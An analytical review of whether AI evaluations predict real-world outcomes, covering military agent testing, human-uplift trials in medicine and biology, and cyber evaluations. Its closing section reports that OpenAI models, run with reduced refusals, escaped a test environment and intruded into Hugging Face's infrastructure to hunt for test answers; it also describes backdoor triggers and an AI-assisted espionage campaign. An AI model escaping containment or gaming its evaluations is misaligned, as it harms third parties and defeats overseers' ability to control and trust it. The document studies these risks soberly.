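| Stability | The objective is fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form messages that nobody specified in advance |
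| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents change, delegate and act quickly, which leaves operators less time |

The first assumption matters because testers can't try every case, so they treat similar cases as equivalent and test one of them. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes two changes to the use of troops. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a unit, so a tester might treat them as equivalent and test only the harmless one.

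In one experiment on composability, an attacker combined two AI models that each seemed safe. Together they produced unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, while each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that combining safe models can be unsafe. It doesn't show how often this would happen on a headquarters staff, because it tested a deliberate attack and not a military command system.

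Supervision can also fail while a person remains formally in charge. The opinion article *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Lavender reportedly flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly put its error rate at 10 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. If the report is accurate, testing Lavender alone would not have shown how little the reviewers could do to catch its errors.

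Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses mostly from descriptions of agents and test methods. They interviewed about a dozen experts but ran no tests of their own. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already address some of the gaps. Not every assumption will fail for every agent. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory and a fixed list of tools is much easier to test than one that keeps learning throughout a campaign.

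### How a correct test result can mislead

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, submarines and aircraft around a naval task group. It draws on radar, airborne surveillance, underwater sensors and allied reports, and decides which sources to query. It also keeps its memory from one watch to the next, so an officer coming on duty inherits an up-to-date picture.

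In a hypothetical example, testers run the agent for one watch and find that 98 per cent of the contacts on its map are correct. The navy argues that the relieving officer can rely on the map because the ship will run the same software that passed the test.

At sea, the radar loses a vessel, and the agent infers that the vessel has kept its course. It passes this inference to the next watch along with what the sensors really observed, without marking which is which. The agent then uses the inference when it interprets new reports. If 2 per cent of the correct entries become uncorrected errors during each watch, the accuracy after ten watches is:

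0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one contact in five is now wrong. Current practice doesn't prompt anyone to repeat the test, because the original result was accurate and the software version hasn't changed. The officer can't see which entries are guesses. Clearing the agent's memory before every watch would restore the test conditions, but it would also remove the function the navy wanted.

A trial lasting ten watches could have found this fault, so part of the problem is that the test was too short. But longer trials can't fully solve the problem if the agent's memory keeps growing over months at sea, or if the agent meets different traffic there than in the trial.

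### What testers could still claim

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably throughout command and control. They set out ten narrower claims and think testers could support some of them if the methods mature.

A tester could claim that an agent works in one stated role under stated conditions. Developers of automated cars already state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then sample test scenarios from that range. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy has good reason to create conditions outside the stated range.

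Testers could also judge the sequence of steps an agent takes, because the agent may have used the wrong tool or taken an unsafe action to produce a plan that looks sound. Reading every sequence would take people a long time, so some researchers use another AI model as the judge, but these models are unreliable judges. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges more suitable for exploring problems than for certifying a system.

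For some dangerous actions, software can check a rule before the agent acts, for example by blocking any action that lacks the required authorisation. Testers can then test the block without having to predict every plan the agent might make. But the rule has to be precise enough for a program to check, and a commander's goal stated in ordinary language usually isn't.

Finally, testers could run the same task many times from the same starting memory and report how much the results vary. Without this figure, they can't tell whether a later difference in results means the agent has changed. The variation can be large. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effects were smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

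### Evidence that expires

Some evidence can only be gathered once a system is in service. Richard and colleagues therefore want those who decide to field an agent to keep revisiting that decision. Evidence would stop being valid under conditions set in advance, and a specific person or office would be responsible for the uncertainty that testing could not remove.

On the ship, the test result might expire after a set number of watches, when someone connects a new tool, or when the agent's behaviour moves outside the range seen in trials. To detect a shift in behaviour, the navy could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, run it on a sample of the live inputs, and compare its outputs with those of the deployed agent. If the outputs differed too much, the responsible officer would have to retest the deployed agent, restrict its use or withdraw it.

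Other industries have rules that could serve as models. Richard and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power for ways to reopen an approval, and to medical devices for plans that let manufacturers make a limited range of pre-approved changes. Nobody has tested these arrangements for AI agents in command and control.

They think the main unresolved question is how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test. If the limit is too strict, normal variation will repeatedly trigger tests, and if it is too loose, old test results will be relied on for too long. A monitor that keeps adjusting its baseline may also miss a slow decline, so they recommend comparing behaviour with a fixed reference as well. Ownership helps only if the owner has testers available and enough authority to take a useful system out of service.

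### Would live benchmarks measure effects?

Governments also test AI to decide which systems to control as possible weapons. American policy has often based this decision on computing power. A 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that such thresholds miss small, specialised systems. Ukraine's forces use modest hardware to run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. There is also a dataset, apparently of Chinese origin, for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

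Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of weaponised AI that doesn't depend on computing power. A system counts if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of these things. It also counts if it materially helps someone achieve them, for instance by reducing the skill an attack requires. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets doesn't count.

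The definition is called effects-based, but a system can meet it through capability alone, before it has had any effect. This makes sense for a rule meant to prevent harm, but it means a regulator still has to infer from a test what the system would do in the world.

To apply the definition, they want independent evaluators to run "live" benchmarks, repeated continuously as data, algorithms and hardware improve. A military benchmark might measure how well a model recognises targets when its sensors degrade, or whether a group of drones finishes its task after simulated losses. A cyber benchmark might measure how quickly a model finds a flaw and how often its attack code works. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-range chips, the government would update its export controls.

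These benchmarks measure capabilities under more realistic conditions and would be better evidence of danger than a count of calculations, but they don't measure the effects that Gupta and Reddie care about most. In their account, AI matters strategically when it lets one side destroy expensive equipment cheaply. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten destroys a vehicle, so each destroyed vehicle costs the attacker $10,000. Better target recognition raises the rate to one in four and lowers the cost to $4,000. If the enemy then uses decoys and nets that reduce the rate to one in twenty, the cost rises to $20,000, even if the model keeps its higher benchmark score.

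Gupta and Reddie concede that developers can optimise for a benchmark and that the choice of what to measure involves contested values. They also concede that central testing could become a bottleneck that favours companies with better access to it, and that a focus on state security could draw attention away from harm to civilians. They don't claim that computing power is irrelevant. They want those who build a benchmark to state what it measures and how far the results should generalise.

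### What lawyers have to foresee

The law of armed conflict requires states to judge a weapon's effects before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Gupta and Reddie describe these reviews as covering a weapon's effects, foreseeable use and operational context as well as its physical composition.

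Legal reviewers have to consider, for example, whether troops can direct a weapon at soldiers and not at civilians. They examine the weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse. They need to know roughly what the weapon will hit, but they don't have to forecast whether a strike will make a government surrender, so a review requires much less prediction than effects-based operations did.

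The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A 2020 report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) distinguished two kinds of predictability in military AI. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular occasion. A drone might identify tanks correctly 99 per cent of the time, as it did in tests, while its commander has no idea whether the next tank it attacks will be in a field or beside a school. Limiting where and when the drone may operate would reduce that uncertainty even if its accuracy stayed the same.

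### Does a live opponent answer the critics?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general capability evaluations cannot show whether an AI model is fit for a military task. They draw an analogy with aviation, where authorities certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles. They want armed forces to keep their established methods, which check that a system meets its specification and fulfils its purpose where people will use it. Those methods include field testing, which ranges from war games and simulations to operations with live forces.

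In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan similarly complain that most benchmarks use clean data and clear tasks, whereas an enemy constantly tries to hide its intentions. They searched a large online archive for studies of language-model benchmarks from 2022 to 2025 and found that only about 2 per cent concerned defence. This was a simple search of public papers, so it leaves out any classified work.

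Critics of benchmarks disagree about what should replace them. Jensen and Atalan would judge AI systems somewhat like junior staff officers and measure the uplift the systems provide. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Comparing a system with people can show that it is useful, but a system that beats the average officer could still make a rare mistake that no officer would make.

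A defender of military testing can reply that operational tests already include adaptation, because a live opposing force tries to defeat the system. A 2023 directive also requires the Pentagon's operational testers to evaluate the autonomous weapons they oversee in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This is a good answer to the claim that all testing resembles a benchmark. Khlaaf and Myers West could accept most of it, since live-force tests are among the methods they defend.

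However, an opposing force can try only the responses it thinks of and has time for. The National Academies discuss backdoor attacks, in which an enemy tampers with training data so that a model fails only when it encounters a hidden trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger. They can make the model fail through a simulated attack and check whether a monitoring system notices, but this doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors.

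Where a test takes place can also make its results misleading. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who repeatedly adjust a weapon for one test setting may make it perform worse elsewhere. A system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe might perform badly in the tropics, even against an enemy who behaves exactly like the opposing force in the test.

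Long experience with a system doesn't remove these problems. Kane and Chaudhry recall that American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew, even though the Patriot had been tested for decades. A later inquiry found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question its sensor readings. The case shows that a serious fault can remain after extensive testing, but it doesn't show how many other faults the testing had caught.

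### Policy and capacity in 2026

Kane and Chaudhry think the United States is adopting military AI much faster than it can test it. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt advanced models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June also called for fast deployment. The memorandum named assurance as one of its four pillars, but didn't specify a responsible office or direct any funding to it.

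In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three. Kane and Chaudhry say the department relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies that sell the models.

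In 2024 tests by an Army corps, Maven, an American targeting system, identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. At those rates, Maven would misidentify 400 of every 1,000 objects, and the analysts 160. Commanders used Maven on a large scale in a 2026 campaign that reached 13,000 strikes. The system may have improved greatly since the tests, but outsiders can't tell because there are no newer public accuracy figures.

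Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security accreditation, a review of whether software endangers the network it runs on, which can take 12 to 18 months. They would keep a separate, independent test of whether the software does what the seller claims. Wallin also worries about excessive process, and would test an AI tool for personnel work very differently from a weapon. Sorting systems this way would free scarce testers for the most dangerous ones, but the Pentagon would still need enough testers to repeat the tests whenever a model changed.

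Richard and colleagues drew their eight assumptions from British and NATO documents as well as American ones, so allied forces face some of the same difficulties. Those documents describe how allies intend to test AI, but they don't show how many testers the allies have or how quickly they could repeat a test after an update.

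## Do test scores predict what people achieve with AI?

DARPA's dogfighting program beat a human pilot in simulation, but pilots kept switching it off in a real aircraft. Testing an AI system alone can miss what happens when a person has to work with it. To find out how much it misses, researchers need to measure, on similar tasks, how well the AI does alone, how well people do without it, and how well they do with it.

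How much an AI model helps people depends on how they use its answers as well as on its test score. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly and people without it answer 40 per cent correctly. If people copy every answer from the model, they gain 50 points. If they ignore it, they gain nothing, and if they tend to follow its advice only when it is wrong, they do worse than before. Researchers in medicine, biology and software have measured how well real users perform with AI.

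### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared all three quantities. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do if this happened at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be the cause. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

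The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The models chose the best course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well as the users on this measure.

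The transcripts show two reasons why the models' ability did not fully carry over to users' answers. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, because users often left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users often left out relevant conditions that had come up in the conversation. When a conversation included a relevant condition, the user listed one at most about half the time.

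Users had little help telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

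When the researchers tested the models alone, they gave each one a complete description written by doctors, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. This explains part of the gap, because the models scored 94.9 per cent on an easier task than the one a medical chatbot has to do. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient could answer a chatbot's questions from experience but might be in pain or frightened, so it is hard to say whether the chatbots would do better or worse in real use than they did in the trial.

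Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted the result. The first was a set of 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. For the second test, they repeated the trial with LLMs playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

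That is a problem for benchmarks that use simulated users to measure effects on people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations, using another AI model as the judge. A majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, which is reasonable evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviour the experts care about. However, the researchers did not measure whether that behaviour changed a real person's health or wellbeing.

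Even trained professionals may not do as well with an AI's help as the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which an LLM improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Biology on a screen

Researchers have tested roughly the same generation of models on biology tasks at a computer and in a laboratory, with very different results. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The question for biosecurity was whether a novice using o3 could do what those experts do.

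Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with the models did better on seven of the eight sets. After statistical adjustment, their overall accuracy was over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those without. That is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

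On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without the models and 27.7 per cent with them. Experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their lower score is not evidence that the novices had become better virologists. The written-test evidence also comes from only ten people, who each answered many questions.

The models' own scores did not consistently predict how well novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 per cent and the novices using them scored 25.3. On a test about human pathogens, the models averaged 41.1 per cent and the novices 41.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent, higher than the best model's 21.1, but a few participants found questions from that exam posted online, which may explain some of their advantage.

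In the one set of tasks without an uplift, both groups received the research paper on which the tasks were based. Novices without models scored slightly higher, at 58.2 per cent compared with 53.4 per cent for those with models. Zhang and colleagues think this is because participants didn't need to search for the paper, which a model might have helped them do. A model's uplift depends on what people would otherwise use, so it can't be measured by testing the model alone.

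Newer models score much higher on the virology test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models working alone and compares them with the novices' 28 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates how far novices score below the models they use, because these novices used older models.

### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google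 and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the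 models might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill gained by doing a task or watching others do it. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But growing cells requires a lot of tacit knowledge, and far more novices succeeded at it than the researchers expected.

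Bad advice seems to have mattered too. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave incorrect details, so people using them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. High scores on biology questions had therefore overstated how well the models could advise on this work, regardless of how people used the advice. The same analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. That should help novices, but a new trial would be needed to show how many could then finish the work.

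Some participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. Participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and someone with months of practice, or better software built around the model, might get more help from it. But the organisers also provided an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find. This made the work easier for both groups, so the trial probably overstates how many novices could succeed without that support, but it could overstate or understate how much the models help.

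Experts who tried to predict the result mostly expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. These were the median forecasts for the three core tasks:

| Group | Success without models | Success with models |
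|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but they imply that the models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the later estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This shows that someone can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps. It doesn't show that virologists are better at predicting uplift, because the groups were small and dividing one median by another is crude.

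After learning the result, most of the forecasters lowered their expectations for future models. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was a 7 per cent success rate with 2026 models and 11 per cent with 2030 models. No repeat seems to be public yet.

### Experienced software developers

People can believe that AI has sped up their work when it has slowed them down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source software projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers who used AI mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

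This result is now mainly of historical interest, because coding models have improved enormously since then. The participants also knew the code unusually well, so they had less to gain from a model's help than newcomers would. But the result is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which users estimate how much AI helps them.

In METR's 2026 follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. If AI helps most with those tasks, leaving them out makes the estimated uplift too small. The estimates pointed towards faster work with AI, but METR considered them weak evidence for this reason. As AI becomes more useful, it may get harder to recruit people for the control group.

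Neither of these results measures the quality of the finished software. A benchmark that checks whether code passes its tests can miss quality problems too, because a program can do what the programmer asked and still be unsafe to use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite a study in which about 40 per cent of the programs written by GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security flaw. That study deliberately used situations in which such flaws were likely, so the figure doesn't apply to all of Copilot's code.

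### A review of 28 cases

The Copilot study is one of 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected from education, healthcare, software and law. They say that in each case, a system did well on a standard measure but did not deliver what people needed. They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring rather than anecdotal".

They group the causes into three types. A test can measure a convenient substitute for what matters. It can measure performance on the day but miss what happens later, for example when students do well with AI but can't do the work without it. Or its average can hide failures among particular groups.

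Using a substitute for the outcome of interest can cause serious errors. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more, so even perfect predictions could have led to the wrong choices. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

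Cases like this show how a good score can mislead, but the review can't show how often that happens. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose the cases, and their table lists only those where they saw a gap. If tests predicted the outcome well in 950 of 1,000 deployments, the other 50 would still be more than enough to fill the table, and a reader who saw only those might think that tests always fail. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to choose deployments before knowing how they turned out.

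Some of the cases are also weaker than the conclusion suggests. In one, tutoring software helped students about as much as human tutors did on the problems they practised. The review treats this as a failure because researchers have rarely measured whether the students could apply what they learned elsewhere, but such measurements might show that they could. In another, a mental-health chatbot reduced symptoms over two to three weeks, and the evidence for longer periods is weak and mixed. The review also infers from research on how memory works that AI-generated study notes would probably harm learning. Several other cases, including the algorithm that predicted costs, don't involve generative AI, which is the review's subject.

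The review presents its evidence inconsistently. Its main text reports that a widely used model for detecting sepsis missed 67 per cent of cases, but its table describes the same model's performance in an outside check as "high or reasonable". The review also gives its own number of cases as 28 in the abstract, 25 later in the text and 24 in the title of the table. These may be editing mistakes, but they make the review a poor basis for a claim about AI systems in general.

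### Scores beside outcomes

The trials in medicine and biology allow a more direct comparison because they tested people using the models, and most also tested the models alone.

| Task | Model alone | People without it | People with it | Gap between people with it and the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant medical condition (Bean and colleagues) | 94.9% | Better than with it | Under 34.5% | More than 60 points lower |
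| Choosing what to do about a medical problem (Bean and colleagues) | 56.3% | About the same as with it | Under 44.2% | More than 12 points lower |
| Molecular biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 49.2% | – | 25.3% | 24 points lower |
| Human pathogen questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.1% (average model) | 10.4% | 41.3% | Almost none |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhang and colleagues) | 21.1% (best model) | – | 27.8% | 7 points higher |
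| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | No comparable score | 6.6% | 5.2% | Unknown |

A forecaster can't predict how people will score with a model by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's own score, since people's scores range from more than 60 points below the model's to 7 points above. The size of this gap also doesn't indicate how much the model helped. People choosing what to do about a medical problem came within about 12 points of the models but gained nothing from using them, whereas novices using models roughly quadrupled their score on the pathogen questions.

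How far users should trust a model depends on how often it is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on the written tests, where the models' answers were usually better than their own. In the laboratory, deferring to a wrong answer could waste days of work. A model's average score would help users decide when to trust it only if the test questions resembled their own.

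### What an imprecise null result shows

The laboratory trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rates were much lower, which made an effect harder to detect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, about 12 per cent of the people using them (nine or ten people) would have finished. The researchers calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only 36 per cent of the time. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

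The trial is much more informative about how many novices succeed with a model. Of the 77 people, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent. This excludes the 27 per cent that forecasters expected, at least for novices like these with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025.

The medical trial also found no significant difference in how well people chose a course of action, but its result is more informative about uplift than the laboratory trial's. With 600 answers in each group, the medical trial had a margin of error on the difference of roughly 6 percentage points either way, only a little narrower than the laboratory trial's 7 or 8. However, about 43 per cent of participants in the medical trial chose correctly, so a gain of 6 points would have been a modest improvement. In the laboratory, where 6.6 per cent succeeded without models, the same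 gain would have nearly doubled the success rate.

Someone estimating the risk of misuse should therefore use the whole range of uplift from 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task and mid-2025 models, rather than assume an uplift of 1 (no effect) just because the difference wasn't significant. The range for 2026 models should be wider, and probably higher, because their advice has improved and nobody has yet measured what novices can do with it.

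## Do test scores predict harm when attackers and defenders adapt?

Nobody was trying to make the participants fail in the trials with patients, novices and programmers. Hackers, however, face defenders who try to stop them, and political campaigns compete with rivals for the same voters. AI models have recently done very well in tests of hacking and persuasion, and there is now some evidence in both fields of what happened after or outside the tests.

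### Simulated attacks without defenders

In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, the attacker's goal is to steal protected data from an internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the test groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and lets a model process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 6 for the newer one, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with much confidence, since chance could easily produce a gap between 3 and 6. The longer trend is much clearer, because two years earlier the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners.

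AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts a month later. The April failure was therefore not a reliable guide to what AI would be able to do even a few weeks later.

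As of July, neither simulation had active defenders. AISI said in April that it planned to build networks with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this work was under way when the newer Mythos Preview finished both simulations.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen in which models tried to advance through a defended network, from first access to full control. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm used security logs and intrusion sensors to check what each model had done. But sensors that record an intruder hinder it much less than a security team that acts on the alarm. A team can disconnect the computer or change the stolen password, forcing the attacker to find another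 way in. A test predicts much more about guarded companies if a security team responds to the attack while the test is running.

Without such a test, AISI had limited its April prediction to small, weakly defended networks.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

Criminals and spies were using AI models in attacks before any model could finish the whole simulation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attempts succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

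People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it was. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or claiming that public information was secret.

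Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish "The Last Ones", nearly seven months after it noticed the campaign. A forecaster who waited for a model to complete a full attack alone would have predicted this kind of misuse too late. The simulation measures what a model can do without help, but the spies' model only had to do most of the work because people could do the rest. Scoring models by the steps or milestones they completed would have given a better warning than counting complete attacks.

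Anthropic's tests had at least correctly indicated that the risk of misuse was rising. They showed hacking ability doubling in six months, and the company had expected misuse to grow. But it was surprised by how quickly attackers used these abilities on a large scale.

It is harder to tell how much AI added. A state's hackers can break into organisations without it, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the thirty they would have breached with their usual tools. Anthropic is also describing its own product and can see only what people do with Claude. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure uplift. If the group would have breached the same organisations anyway, AI only saved it labour, but if it had the staff for only five targets, AI may have made most of the campaign possible.

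### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal infrastructure. Over a weekend, the system took many thousands of actions, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved from one group of computers to another. It reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

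Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The company didn't yet know who was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it. The company had been running an internal test of their hacking ability, with the models set to refuse attacks less often than usual. They escaped the test environment and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

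OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured "do apply in real-world settings". The incident supports this and goes further than AISI's cautious prediction, because the models got into Hugging Face even though it had monitoring and a security team, which AISI's simulations lacked. The defenders then detected and stopped them, so the attack only partly succeeded. One intrusion isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar companies would have kept the same models out.

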